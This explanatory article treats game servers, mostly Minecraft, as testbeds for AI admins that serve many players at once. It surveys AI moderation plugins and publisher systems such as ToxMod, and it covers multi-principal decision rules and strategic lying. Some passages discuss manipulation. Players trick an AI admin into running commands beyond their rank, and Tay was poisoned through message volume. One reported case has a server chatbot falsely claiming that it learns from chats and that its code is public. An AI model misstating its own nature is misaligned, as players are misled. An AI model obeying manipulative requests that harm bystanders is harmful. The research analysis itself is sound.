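# Multiplayer game servers as testbeds for AI agents that serve many people at once

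## Game servers and the people an AI admin answers to

A multiplayer game server is a program that players' computers connect to. It holds the shared copy of the game world and tracks where players are, what they carry and what they have built. In many games, the company that sells the game runs all the servers. In others, especially the block-building game Minecraft, anyone may run a server, write its rules and choose its staff, and some operators now give part of the work to an AI system. An AI moderator judges what players say or do, and flags or punishes rule violations. An AI admin can also change the game world, hand out items, alter permissions and run server commands. Because an AI admin takes requests from everyone who plays on the server, it is a small working example of the general problem of how one agent should act for many people who want different things.

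Suppose a community server, a copy of the game that players or a small group run for themselves, has forty regular players and an AI admin. One evening a player called Tomas says in chat that he wants the oak forest by the river cleared so he can build a market there. Another player, Wren, is offline, but a week earlier she asked in the same chat that people leave the trees alone. The admin could remove the forest with a command or two, faster than Tomas could fell a single tree. It could also refuse, offer him other ground, clear half, or wait until Wren logs in. No rule mentions the forest, so neither player has a right to it, and almost anything the admin does, including waiting, will leave one of them with less than they asked for.

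Two listings on the add-on site Modrinth, *AdminGPT* and *AIServerHost*, offer AI agents that read chat and run commands on request or mediate quarrels.

### Who runs a server, and who may do what

People who play Minecraft together usually do so on a server run by an unpaid amateur, according to *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities* (Frey and Sumner, 2018). By default, the founder makes every decision alone and supplies all the time and money. The server starts with almost no rules. *Governing online goods* (Frey, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) adapts a list of such defaults from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources: anyone can enter, each member can take any physically possible action, and people keep whatever they can obtain and defend.

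Owners move away from that state partly by handing out permission levels, which are ranks that determine which commands a player may run. *Permission*, a page in the manual for the Minecraft server control tool MCDReforged, lists five. The owner can reach the physical machine, admins control the game server, helpers are trusted members who assist the admins, users are ordinary players, and guests have the lowest rank. On many servers, people would call the helpers moderators and the users regulars.

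Players of different ranks have very different powers. PaperMC's *Permissions* lists the defaults for a version of the server software. Under these defaults, an ordinary player can ask for help, see who is online and send private messages, but cannot give out items, kick or ban anyone, or use the "fill" command. That command replaces every block in a region with a chosen block, so filling a forest with air removes it. In Microsoft's list of commands, both "fill" and "kick" require the rank of Game Director.

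Minecraft's Java edition, the original version for computers, ranks its operators differently. According to *Minecraft Op Permission Levels*, a help page from the hosting company GameServerKings, level 2 unlocks most gameplay commands, level 3 adds bans and kicks, and level 4 adds everything else, including shutting the server down. Each level includes the powers of those below it, so an owner who wants an AI only to moderate must also give it commands that can destroy players' buildings. PaperMC's software avoids this problem by giving each command its own permission, which lets owners grant commands one at a time. GameServerKings says owners most often lose a world by giving everyone level 4, and the warning presumably applies to AI admins too.

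An AI admin can also let players get around the limits of their rank. Even a guest can usually type in chat, and the agent turns chat into commands. Tomas cannot run "fill" himself, but he can ask the AI admin to run it, and the server will check only the agent's rank unless the software also checks who made the request. Without that check, the agent's judgement determines whether Tomas's rank still limits what he can do.

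The other instrument is the plugin, an add-on that changes what a server does, including how people govern it. Players have written thousands of free ones, for things like whitelists (lists of who may enter), markets and staff hierarchies. Frey and Sumner describe Lockette, which creates private storage to prevent theft between players, and WorldBorder, which limits the world's size to save disk space. If the owner had installed a plugin for private land, Wren could have claimed the forest, and the AI admin would have had little to decide. The admin has discretion over whatever the rules and plugins leave open, which is nearly everything on a new server.

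### What the logs hold

The standard server keeps no searchable history of what players do to the world. *Logs and Rollback system*, a request on the game's feedback site, names this as one of the main reasons many owners turn to modified server software, where plugins can record such a history. *Commands*, the reference page for one such plugin, CoreProtect, lists what it can store: blocks that players place or break, chat messages, commands, items put into or taken out of chests, kills, logins and logouts, the text on signs, and username changes. Punishments have no category of their own, but staff can search the stored commands for lines that begin with "/ban" or "/kick". A ban that another program imposes without a typed command may leave no such line.

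Owners install these tools mainly to deal with griefing, which means deliberately spoiling the game for other players, for example by burning down a forest because another player is fond of it. CoreProtect can reverse the damage. One example command undoes an hour of griefing by a single player within twenty blocks of the person who types it.

The records have two weaknesses for research. First, owners control them. CoreProtect's *Configuration* explains how to switch off logging for chosen players, commands or worlds, and an owner can delete old entries, including day-old ones if they use the server's console. Second, a log can't record unstated intentions. Clearing trees for a market and clearing them out of spite produce the same rows in the database, and Wren's wish is recorded only because she happened to type it. The plugin also has no category for the text an AI model received before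 it acted or the reasons it gave, so anyone who wants to study the agent's decisions has to store those separately.

### Community servers and publisher-run games

In a publisher-run game, the company that sells the game controls the servers, the rules and the punishments, so a researcher who wants to test an agent there needs the company's cooperation. The owner of a community server can install an agent without asking the company, and the owners of other servers can choose differently.

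Minecraft has both arrangements. Its developer, the Microsoft subsidiary Mojang, moderates Realms, the private worlds it rents out by subscription, and the servers of its official business partners, according to the *Minecraft* guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. On these servers, an automated filter classifies chat and passes harmful messages to human reviewers. In *Addressing Player Chat Reporting Tool*, a notice about an update to the Java edition, Mojang wrote that it did not monitor chat on independently run private servers and used no bots to alter or delete it.

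Server owners' independence has limits. Under the same notice, servers of any size must follow Mojang's rules, and players on all of them can report one another to the company, whose investigators may suspend or ban the offender. Mojang can also press owners to change their own rules. 2b2t is one of the largest "anarchy" servers, which are known for having almost no rules, but its terms became much stricter about hate speech at the end of 2025. GamesRadar+'s *15 years later, infamous Minecraft anarchy servers strengthen chat moderation* (2026) attributes the change to a request from Mojang, citing the server's own team. Mojang's *Minecraft End(er)-User License Agreement (“EULA”)* permits people to develop tools and plugins as long as these do not seem official, which leaves room for an AI admin.

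### Principals and bystanders

A principal is a person or body whose wishes an agent should serve. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lists three kinds: Anthropic itself; operators, who build something on the model and accept responsibility for its proper use; and users, who talk to it. It distinguishes them from third parties, whose interests the model should weigh but whose instructions it need not follow. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a similar order of authority for instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. On a game server, the owner who pays for access to the model is the operator or developer, and the players are the users.

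| Party | What they want from the AI admin | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A lively server, bearable costs, obedience to the server's rules | Principal with the most authority on the server |
| Staff | Relief from tedious work, respect for their own rulings | Principals, within the powers the owner gives them |
| Regulars | Safety for what they have built, a say over shared land | Principals |
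| Newcomers | Help, and the same treatment as regulars | Principals, often with lower rank |
| Griefers | Commands that wreck other people's work | Principals as players, but with no claim to help in griefing |
| Parents | A safe place for their child | Affected only |
| Game publisher | Compliance with its terms, a good name | Affected only, though its terms bind the owner |
| Model provider | Compliance with its usage policies | Principal under its own rules, usually silent |

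Some of these entries are open to dispute. The eSafety Commissioner notes that multiplayer is off by default on a child's Minecraft account, so parents matter because one has to turn it on, even though the AI admin will probably never hear from that parent afterward. Griefers are hard to classify because players don't identify themselves as griefers when they join. The agent has to decide whether to help based on a player's request and what it knows about the player.

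Wren takes no part in the conversation when Tomas asks for the forest. Read literally, Anthropic's scheme therefore places her closer to a third party than to a user, so the agent should consider her interests but does not act for her. But an owner who installs an AI admin for the whole server would surely want it to act for her too, whether or not she is logged in. Under Anthropic's scheme, the agent may treat the request as a job for Tomas with a possible side effect on someone else, while under the owner's view it has conflicting wishes from two people it serves equally.

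That second situation defines a multi-principal agent, a single agent that serves several principals whose wishes may conflict, as the AI admin does when Tomas wants a market where Wren wants trees. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe each user as an independent principal with private information, goals and a level of authority, and point out that one action can benefit some users while harming others. The interfaces of the models they tested had no separate roles for different people, so the researchers had to put everyone's messages into one user's turn and label each with a name. A server owner who connects one of these models to a busy chat faces the same limitation.

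Multi-stakeholder alignment requires more, because the agent must act acceptably toward everyone its actions affect, including people who give it no instructions. For example, when an AI admin stops a stranger from pressing a ten-year-old for her address, it protects her parents' interests as well as hers. An agent could balance the wishes of Tomas and Wren perfectly and still fail at this, for instance by settling their quarrel with a joke that no parent would want a child to read.

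### Why researchers look at servers

Game servers are attractive as testbeds partly because they host many separate communities. Frey and Sumner compared 5,216 Minecraft servers, each with its own founder and mix of plugins. The median server, however, had room for only six players at a time and lasted eight weeks. The data date from 2014 to 2016 and concern human administrators. The study shows that comparison on this scale is possible, but not how many servers are big enough for an AI admin to face dozens of competing wishes.

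The conflicts are also real. Yang and colleagues generated the users' characters for their tests, and in two of the three tasks a language model spoke for them. But nobody told Wren to care about the forest, and she may argue, sulk, recruit friends or lie to get her way. Frey and Sumner observe that vandalism is endemic on Minecraft servers, especially the larger ones.

If the AI admin makes a bad decision about the forest, the owner can restore it from the log, though an owner can't roll back harassment. In *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions*, Frey, Keegan and Krafft (2019) concede that rule by one administrator carries much less risk in a small voluntary group, and that administrators have a reason to adapt to their members' needs where people can easily found or leave communities. They offer this as a possible reply to their own criticism of top-down design,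 but doubt that it holds once a community grows large. The ease of leaving also complicates research, because players who dislike the AI admin may go elsewhere, and a survey of those who remain will make it look more popular than it was.

With many servers and good logs, researchers can try to learn what effects an AI admin has. A natural experiment is a comparison that relies on a change the researchers did not assign but that resembles random assignment. For example, if a model provider's outage disables the AI admin on some servers for a weekend, researchers can compare griefing there with griefing on similar servers that use another provider. In a field experiment, researchers assign the treatment themselves in a real setting, such as by tossing a coin for each of sixty willing owners to decide which servers get an AI admin that month.

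The forest example offers three things to measure in either design. The first is how the agent weighs conflicting wishes, including whether it looks for Wren's objection at all and how much it lets that objection count against the market. The second is fairness, which could be tested by having a newcomer make the request in the same words and checking whether the agent gives the same answer. The third is resistance to manipulation. Tomas might claim that the owner has already agreed or that Wren has changed her mind, or he might describe the forest as a fire hazard.

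Researchers have to measure all three together, since an agent can do well on one by failing at another. An AI admin that refuses every request treats all players alike and resists manipulation, but it ignores what Tomas wants and would be just as useless to Wren when she asked for help replanting.

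## What AI moderators and admins do on servers today

AI systems on game servers follow similar steps. Software collects chat, speech or game data, and a model assesses it. The software then acts on the assessment or leaves the decision to a person, and players can sometimes appeal. Game companies have run systems like this for more than a decade, mostly to punish abusive players. Plugins for community servers provide agents that can also rebuild the world or hand out items, but few owners seem to have installed them.

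### Four plugins and one forest

The plugins differ most in what stops a player from misusing the agent's powers. AdminGPT, released in April 2023, passes chat to OpenAI's GPT-4 or the older GPT-3.5, and the model answers questions or runs commands. In the developer's examples on Modrinth, a player who asks for apples gets a few, while a player who asks for diamonds is refused because the admin has to keep the game fair, and gets advice on where to mine instead. The model's judgement is the only safeguard, since the plugin does not check a player's permissions. A well-worded request could therefore get the model to damage what other players share, such as by removing a forest. The developer warns owners not to run the plugin on a live server with people they don't trust.

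GameMasterMC gives a model wider powers and more information. According to Modrinth's *GameMasterMC*, the model receives the online players' names, locations and health, along with nearby creatures, the server's plugins and its recent logs. It can teleport players, give items, edit blocks and run console commands. The owner can limit who talks to it, turn off its actions or deny it the console. Those settings could keep Tomas away from the agent altogether, but they don't distinguish a request for apples from a request for an empty riverbank. The plugin also works with small models on the owner's machine, including one that needs about 6 GB of memory. Running the model locally would help in an experiment, because no provider could update it halfway through.

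By default, the MCAI plugin immediately runs only commands on a list of safe ones, according to Modrinth's *MCAI*. Any other command, from banning a player to giving someone a diamond sword, waits for a human admin's approval and lapses if nobody responds. The listing gives the waiting time as three minutes in one place and ten in another. The plugin can also join up to ten commands into a chain that the admin approves once, so a single approval might cover clearing a forest, levelling the ground and building a market. Players can cancel their own pending requests, but anyone else who objects would have to be online to persuade the admin.

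MCAI also moderates chat. Every thirty minutes, a model reviews what players have written and may deduct points from their behaviour scores. Players get a yellow card at −30 and a red card at −60, which removes them from the server once an admin approves. They regain five points per review, so someone at −30 needs three hours without further deductions to get back to zero. Players can look up their scores, and admins can read the model's reasoning for the latest review. The plugin trusts admins' messages and lets them declare rules, so it is probably not much use against an abusive admin.

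According to Modrinth, the code of AIServerHost, a Minecraft plugin that appeared in June 2026, prevents its AI model from filling blocks, giving items, changing anyone's rank or running arbitrary commands. The plugin sends each chat message, along with up to a hundred messages of history, to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the model picks one of ten actions. When players argue, it can mediate, question them, ask someone online for testimony or search CoreProtect's block records. It can ban a player for up to ten minutes by itself, but for a longer ban it can only log a request for a human admin.

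If Tomas cut down the trees by hand, the block records would identify him only if Wren complained within three days, because the plugin searches no further back. The model probably couldn't retrieve her original message, because she wrote it a week ago and a busy server gets through a hundred messages in much less time than that. It would have to rely on her account or find a witness. The model can also pause its monitoring for up to half an hour when the conversation seems casual, which reduces model fees but means it may miss the start of a quarrel.

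Each ban is limited to ten minutes, but none of the listed restrictions forbids a second ban when the first ends. Neither AIServerHost nor MCAI has a command for appeals, so a punished player must find a human staff member, and a ten-minute ban will usually have ended by then.

AdminGPT, GameMasterMC and MCAI are full AI admins because they can change the world or run server commands. AIServerHost is an AI moderator that also mediates. Other plugins only classify speech. For instance, Modrinth's *AI Chat Moderation* is advertised as using a model to sort harmful messages into twelve categories, such as threats and hate speech, before or after they reach other players. The owner sets how confident the model must be in each category and what response follows.

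### What owners report

Download counts suggest that few servers use these plugins. AdminGPT, last updated about three years ago at version 1.2-alpha, had 461 downloads on Modrinth and 354 on CurseForge, another add-on site. AIServerHost, at version 1.0.0, had 3 downloads on Modrinth in June 2026. GameMasterMC, also at 1.0.0, had none in May, according to BoxToPlay's *GameMasterMC*, a hosting company's copy of the listing. The last two counts may have risen since. A download doesn't show that anyone ran the plugin with real players, so a researcher who wants to study an AI admin at work will probably have to find a willing server owner and install one.

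The fullest account by an owner describes an agent with no powers on Autcraft, a Minecraft server for autistic people. In 2023, AutismFather announced in *Introducing AI on Autcraft!* that players could talk to the server in a special chat channel. According to the owner's technical notes, the code sends the player's conversation to an OpenAI model with instructions to answer as if it were the server and keep its replies suitable for children. The instructions also cover the server's ranks and some of its history. The code calls everyone "Player" to protect their identities and allows each person twenty exchanges a day to limit the cost. The owner describes the AI as more of a toy than a tool, and a disclaimer reminds players that it is sometimes wrong and has no authority over rules or decisions.

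Players liked it. One posted a conversation in which the agent claimed that it learned from its chats with players and that its code was public. The link it gave to the code led to an error page. The claim about learning was almost certainly false too, because the owner's code sends the model only the current conversation. An agent that invented a server rule as easily could do real harm if it also banned players, so the disclaimer was sensible.

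Autcraft's design also means that the agent never has to weigh one player's wishes against another's, as an admin might when two players each want the admin on their side. Ten people can use the channel at once, but each sees only their own messages and the replies to them, and the model handles each conversation separately.

### How Call of Duty listens to voice chat

In publisher-run games, by contrast, AI moderators serve enormous numbers of players but have narrow powers. The best-documented case is Activision's shooting game series Call of Duty, which uses ToxMod, a voice moderation system from the company Modulate. Activision began a trial in North America in August 2023 and extended the system to the rest of the world, except the Asia-Pacific region, that November.

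ToxMod analyzes voice chat in stages because audio is expensive to process. Modulate's chief executive told Olaizola Rosenblat (2025), in *Hearing the Problem*, that an hour of audio costs as much to process as millions of tokens (word fragments) of text. In the first stage, the software monitors conversations without recording and transcribing every word. It looks for warning signs such as shouting, crying, players going unusually quiet, or an unfamiliar adult drawing a child into a one-on-one conversation. According to Modulate's *The Impact of AI Voice Moderation*, conversations with these signs move to a second stage, where the software examines slang, tone and how the players respond to each other to distinguish competitive banter from harassment. In the third stage, it passes the most likely violations to Activision.

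In evidence to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, Modulate gave a longer list of what the second stage considers. It includes players' reports, events in the game, each speaker's record of misconduct and differences between the speakers, such as an adult talking to a child. Modulate wrote that the software then gives each offence a category and a severity score. Listeners' reactions can change that score. PC Gamer's *Call of Duty enlists AI to eavesdrop on voice chat* cites Modulate's policy on a racial slur that some Black players have reclaimed. Under that policy, the system rates the slur much more severely if it clearly offends others in the conversation.

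A separate product, Community Sift, checks text in near real time. It blocked over 45 million messages between November 2023 and October 2024, according to Activision's *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* (2024). Community Sift covered twenty languages, compared with five for voice moderation. Software also sorts players' reports about usernames and sends the critical ones to human moderators.

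In early 2024, Activision (2024) announced that only one in five users had reported the disruptive behaviour that its voice moderation found, which gave the company a reason to search for abuse instead of waiting for complaints. By then, the system had led to penalties for more than two million accounts.

### Who decides on the penalty

Sources disagree about what happens after ToxMod flags a conversation. In *Call of Duty Takes Aim at Voice Chat Toxicity* (2023), Activision promised a system that would identify toxic speech in real time and "enforce against" it. But in answers to players' questions, which PC Gamer quoted on the day the trial began, the company said that the system "only submits reports" and that Activision decides on enforcement. PC Gamer took this to mean that a person would, at least in theory, judge each case first. In Modulate's case study, flagged conversations also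 go to human moderators. The ESA, the industry's trade association, wrote only that violations "may require additional reviews" before Activision settles on a penalty.

Olaizola Rosenblat's case study includes a fictional scenario in which an extremist tries to recruit a thirteen-year-old, and the system restricts the extremist's communication while a moderator reviews the recording. This is weak evidence about what Activision does, but the software allows something similar. Modulate told Ofcom that a customer can leave the final decision to moderators or let ToxMod's reports trigger automated bans for the worst offences.

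Activision (2025) made its most direct statement about human review on an August 2025 support page, where it wrote that its security team thoroughly reviews all infractions before enforcement. However, Activision's *Call of Duty Security and Enforcement Policy* describes the team as validating "detection methods" before enforcement, and a team can approve a method once and then let it produce thousands of penalties without reviewing each one. In November 2025, Activision's *Player Safety & Positive Play* (2025) described ToxMod and Community Sift as part of a "detection layer" that feeds the company's own enforcement systems, but did not specify how often a person intervenes between detection and enforcement.

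According to the November report, Activision had issued over 8 million warnings and 8.3 million enforcements in Black Ops 6 and the free-to-play Warzone since Black Ops 6 launched in October 2024. The enforcement total combines offensive voice chat, text and usernames, and includes chat restrictions and forced name changes. At roughly 22,000 enforcements a day, spending one minute on each would fill about 46 eight-hour shifts daily. Activision could afford that, so the volume alone does not rule out human review. The statements fit together best if Activision's systems, not ToxMod, issue the punishments, and people review some share of cases that outsiders can't estimate.

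A player who thinks the system wrongly flagged their speech has little recourse. Under the enforcement policy, players may appeal only permanent bans, not muted microphones or week-long suspensions. Activision will overturn a permanent ban only if it finds that someone hacked the account and committed the offence, so a player cannot win an appeal by showing that the remark was a joke between friends.

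### Systems that punish on their own

At Riot Games, the company behind the team game League of Legends, it was much clearer that software made the moderation decisions. Kou and Gui (2020), who studied Riot's AI-led moderation system in 2019, report in *Mediating Community-AI Interaction through Situated Explanation* that the company had used it since 2014. After players reported someone, the software read the reports and the reported player's chat, decided whether the player had broken the rules and chose a penalty, from a chat ban to permanent suspension. No person took part in these steps. Riot's support staff reviewed penalties only in rare cases, after the player had contacted them.

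Unlike ToxMod, the system therefore depended on reports. If most League of Legends players did not report abuse, as was true of most Call of Duty players, much of it would never have reached the software.

Riot gave punished players some evidence in a "reform card", which named the penalty and linked to their chat from the match. Many posted these chat logs on Riot's public forum and asked other players to explain the decision. Kou and Gui analysed 112 of the forum's discussions, containing 3,970 comments. In one, a player had been suspended for fourteen days after calling a teammate, who was playing the monkey character Wukong, a "braindead monkey". The player considered the insult mild, but another disagreed. Players also argued over whether the software understood context or just searched for forbidden words. They couldn't tell, because Riot had not released the technical details. Players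 could contest penalties on the forum, but it had no power to lift them. Riot closed it in March 2020.

FACEIT, a platform for competitive matches with about 30 million users, uses an AI moderator called Minerva. Maria Laura Scuri of FACEIT's parent company told PC Gamer (*AI is listening*, 2024) that Minerva acts alone on the kinds of offence it classifies correctly 99% of the time. It sends less certain cases to a person, whose decision then helps train the model. Users punished by mistake can appeal to a human reviewer.

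That appeal matters more as the number of penalties grows. If one in a hundred of Activision's 8.3 million enforcements were mistaken, 83,000 penalties would be wrong, and most of those players could not appeal. Minerva also moderates some conduct other than speech. FACEIT trained it to recognise when a player deliberately blocks a teammate's movement, and it compares accounts to find banned people who have returned under a new name. It is still only a moderator, since Scuri does not describe it as able to change the game itself.

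The same article covers ProtectMe, a program that runs on a child's computer and reads chat and game events. It alerts the parents to bullying or the sharing of personal details without sending them the chat log. Roblox, a platform where users build games for one another, has adopted machine learning to moderate voice chat. According to a PC Gamer headline, people still did better than the software in some cases after a year of use.

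### What researchers can get

Researchers who partner with a publisher can get data on a scale that no community server could match. *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2025) uses ToxMod's results for one game mode in the month after Modern Warfare III came out. The data cover 8.8 million players and 15.6 million matches, in 207 million records that each describe one player in one match. ToxMod flagged the player in about one in 2,700 records.

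Because abuse was so rare, the researchers asked whom the software should listen to if it could not afford to hear everyone. Their algorithm decides at the start of a match whether to monitor each player. It estimates the probability *p* that the player will be abusive from eight facts, including skill, recent reports and whether friends are on the same team. It monitors the player if

*p* + *δs* > *c*

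where *s* measures how uncertain the estimate is, *δ* sets how much the operator values learning more, and *c* is the cost of listening. The *δs* term makes the software sometimes monitor players it knows little about, so that later estimates improve. The researchers replayed the recorded matches and compared this rule with two others that relied on each player's own history. For any given amount of monitoring, theirs caught more of the abuse. Playing alongside friends was one of the strongest predictors, so a publisher that adopted the rule would listen more to people who play in groups.

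The study uses ToxMod's verdicts as ground truth, so it can show how to find more of what ToxMod would flag, but not whether ToxMod was right. Its data also don't cover what players wanted from the system. A community server has far fewer players, but its owner can give a researcher the chat, the block history and sometimes the agent's own records. AIServerHost logs every step of the model's analysis and keeps the log for thirty days by default, which supplies some of what CoreProtect doesn't record.

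| System | Kind | Inputs | Powers | Human check | Data open to researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdminGPT | Admin | Chat | Answers players, runs commands | None built in | Server logs, if the owner agrees |
| GameMasterMC | Admin | Players, world, plugins, logs | Edits blocks, gives items, moves players, runs console commands | Owner can restrict users and actions | Server logs, if the owner agrees |
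| MCAI | Admin | Chat, players, time, weather | Runs commands, scores behaviour | Admin approves risky commands and kicks | Scores, chat log and latest reasoning, if the owner agrees |
| AIServerHost | Moderator and mediator | Chat, testimony, three days of block records | Mediates, bans for up to ten minutes | Admin decides on longer bans | Log of the model's steps, if the owner agrees |
| AI Chat Moderation | Speech classifier | Chat | Flags messages, triggers the owner's chosen response | Owner sets thresholds | Flagged messages, if the owner agrees |
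| Autcraft's talking server | Chat companion | One player's conversation | Talks | Staff keep all decisions | Owner's account and public forum posts |
| ToxMod in Call of Duty | Speech classifier | Voice, reports, player history | Reports offences to Activision | Moderators review, to an unclear extent | Proprietary data, through partnership |
| League of Legends (as of 2019) | Moderator | Reports, reported players' chat | Bans from chat, suspends accounts | Rare, after a player contacts support | Public forum posts until 2020 |
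| Minerva on FACEIT | Moderator | Voice, text, conduct in play, account data | Punishes alone where 99% accurate | Review of uncertain cases, human appeals | Company statements |

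## How one agent can weigh the wishes of many players

An owner can restrict who gives orders to an AI admin and which commands it may run. Within those limits, the AI still has to weigh Wren's fondness for the forest against Tomas's market. Writing this decision in its standard mathematical form makes it easier to see what the owner has to settle and where players have a reason to lie.

### The decision as a formula

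Yang and colleagues describe the agent's task as choosing, from the actions that the rules allow, the one that gives its users the largest weighted total of benefit:

maximise Σ *wᵢ* *Uᵢ*(*a*; *Cᵢ*, *pᵢ*), where *a* must lie in *F*(*C*ˢʰᵃʳᵉ, *Π*)

The sign Σ means that the agent works out the expression after it for every user and adds up the results.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the forest example |
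|---|---|---|
| *a* | An action open to the agent | Clearing the trees, refusing, splitting the land |
| *Uᵢ* | Utility: a number for how good the action is for user *i* | What a market is worth to Tomas |
| *wᵢ* | The priority weight of user *i*, which is zero or more | How much Tomas's benefit counts in the total |
| *Cᵢ* | The private context of user *i*, hidden from the agent until that user shares it | Wren's reasons for loving the forest |
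| *pᵢ* | The authority level of user *i* | Guest, regular, owner |
| *C*ˢʰᵃʳᵉ | The context that users share | Public chat, the map |
| *Π* | The policy, meaning the explicit rules | "The owner's word is final" |
| *F* | The set of actions that the policy permits | Whatever remains once the owner has spoken |

The policy contains two kinds of rule. Under a precedence rule, the agent may not satisfy a request at the expense of a conflicting one from somebody with more authority. Under an access rule, it may reveal private information only to people whom the policy authorises. The agent may not break either kind of rule, however much other players would benefit. If the owner's wishes were instead only given a large weight, the combined benefit to enough other players could still override them.

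*Harness-MU* (2026), a system that builds on this formula, treats the agent's separate replies to every user and any commands it runs as a single action. An AI admin that refuses Tomas, asks the owner for a ruling and leaves a message for Wren has taken one action, and each of the three may judge it differently.

Yang and colleagues take the weights in the formula as given. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, argues that conflicts between principals can't have a purely technical solution because somebody must choose whose interests take precedence. An ordinary language model won't have learned suitable weights in training. Yang and colleagues point out that developers who train models on human preferences typically reduce those preferences to a single score for each answer. A single score can't show that an answer is good for Tomas but bad for Wren.

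### Three defensible answers to one request

Suppose five players care about the forest: Tomas, two friends who would rent stalls in his market, Wren, and the owner, who also likes trees. The invented numbers below show what each outcome is worth to each player.

| Action | Tomas | First friend | Second friend | Wren | Owner | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear it | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
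| Refuse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 13 | 1 |
| Split the land | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 17 | 3 |

Under the utilitarian rule, which gives every player the same weight and picks the highest sum, the admin should clear the forest, for a total of 18. Under the egalitarian rule, which makes the worst-off player as well off as possible, it should split the land, since nobody then gets less than 3. If the owner's wishes take precedence, the admin should refuse.

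Efficiency can't settle the matter, because no alternative to any of these three outcomes would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in several studies with human subjects, how fair people found a division depended heavily on how equal it left everyone. This gives some support to splitting, which leaves the five players within one point of each other, whereas clearing leaves them six points apart. But under splitting, Tomas and his friends would lose half of what they wanted for the sake of two people, and they might not think that fair.

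Changing the owner's weight can produce any of the three answers without a precedence rule. If the other four players each have a weight of 1 and the owner has a weight of *w*, clearing scores 18, splitting scores 13 + 4*w*, and refusing scores 8 + 5*w*. Clearing wins when *w* is below 1.25, splitting wins between 1.25 and 5, and refusing wins above 5. An owner who tells the admin that her opinion "counts a bit more" has probably chosen splitting, perhaps without realizing it.

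A researcher can't tell from a server log which of these choices was aligned. If the log contains a "fill" command that removed the trees, the admin may have added up everyone's benefit, followed the majority, or obeyed the last person who spoke. A refusal could come from respect for the owner or from a habit of refusing everything. To judge the decision, the researcher needs a rule, written down beforehand, that the owner wanted the admin to follow, and some measure of what the outcomes were worth to the players.

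That measure is hard to get. Shelton (2000) recognised in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* that scores from an agent's different users may not be comparable. If Wren doubles all her scores because she thinks in marks out of ten, her preferences haven't changed, but splitting now has the higher total, by 21 to 18. Players may also keep quiet about what they want. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) tests how an agent handles this when it plans a trip for several simulated people in a group chat. They speak only when the agent addresses them or when a plan violates something they feel strongly about, so an agent that never asks will plan badly. The agent may ask someone to compromise or split the group into parties with separate itineraries, but splitting carries a penalty because the agent could otherwise use it to avoid resolving any disagreement. Dividing a forest can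 have a similar drawback, since half a forest may be worth less than half as much to Wren.

### Why players would misstate their wishes

Once players know how the admin decides, some of them can do better by lying. Suppose the admin asks everyone to score each option from 0 to 6 and picks the one with the highest total. Wren expects clearing to win by a point, so she gives splitting a 6 instead of her honest 4. Splitting then wins with 19, and she gets an outcome worth 4 to her instead of 0. Tomas can respond by scoring splitting at 0, which lowers its total to 16 and lets clearing win.

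If the agent looks after the worst-off player, Wren can gain from a different lie. She can claim that splitting is worth nothing to her, which reduces the lowest score for splitting to 0. Refusal then wins with a lowest score of 1, and she keeps the whole forest. Only giving the owner precedence removes the incentive to lie, because nobody else's answer matters.

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that this is a general problem. In an ordinary assistance game, an AI system helps one person whose goals it doesn't know at first, and both want that person to succeed. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales this version up to far more complicated goals, still with one human and one assistant. When the system serves several people, it pursues some combination of their interests while each person pursues their own, so the game is no longer fully cooperative.

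Fickinger and colleagues used a theorem that Allan Gibbard published in 1973 to prove that very few decision rules always make honesty a player's best policy. Their result covers rules that don't involve chance, in cases where people care much more about what the agent will do than about the effort of showing it what they want. In those cases, honesty is always best only if the rule allows just two outcomes or lets one person decide. An AI admin could therefore take an honest majority vote between clearing and refusing, but only if it drops the compromise. If it keeps all three options and wants honest answers, it has to let one player decide. Gibbard extended the theorem to lotteries in 1978. Chance allows a mixture of these kinds of rules, such as drawing a player's name from a hat and letting that player choose.

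The researchers also built an example in which two simulated people each walked a path through a small grid, and software inferred from both paths what the pair valued. A program then searched for the path that would serve the second person best. When the two people's goals overlapped, the best path was the honest one. When their goals had nothing in common, the second person did better by taking a path that gave a false impression. Such lies are usually exaggerations, and Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a follow-up with the same main title, proved that a computer can find them quickly, so the difficulty of working out a good lie offers little protection.

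Their real-world case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and designed to learn from the people who talked to it. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks by sending it a great many extremely racist messages. An AI admin that learned from players' reactions would be vulnerable to both the extremity and the volume of messages, and a group of teenagers can easily send more messages than Wren.

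Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied the common method of training a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. They proved that for an existing method designed to combine diverse preferences, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In their example, the rater exaggerates about a feature that nobody really cares about, which shifts the whole model toward what that rater wants. But any method that always makes honesty a rater's best strategy will, in the worst case, achieve at most 1/*k* of the best possible total benefit, where *k* is the number of raters (a fifth for five players).

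Kleine Buening and colleagues partly solve this problem by taking the median of people's estimated preferences instead of the sum. In a simplified version applied to the forest, the median score is 6 for clearing, 3 for splitting and 1 for refusing, so clearing wins, and no single player can gain by misreporting. If Wren raises her score for splitting from 4 to 6, for example, the median stays at 3. But the admin can no longer tell whether she mildly dislikes the market or would leave the server over it.

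Another remedy is to make people give something up when they lie. In what Fickinger and colleagues call a "collegial" mechanism, people get a large enough part of their benefit from their own actions, and the agent learns from those actions instead of from what people tell it. Wren can type that she loves the forest in two seconds, but planting saplings there takes an evening she could have spent on something else. Suppose benefits are whole numbers no larger than *M*, and people give their own action *β* times as much importance as the agent's. In a single choice, a false demonstration then loses a person at least *β* and gains them at most *M*, so lying never benefits them if *β* is greater than *M*.

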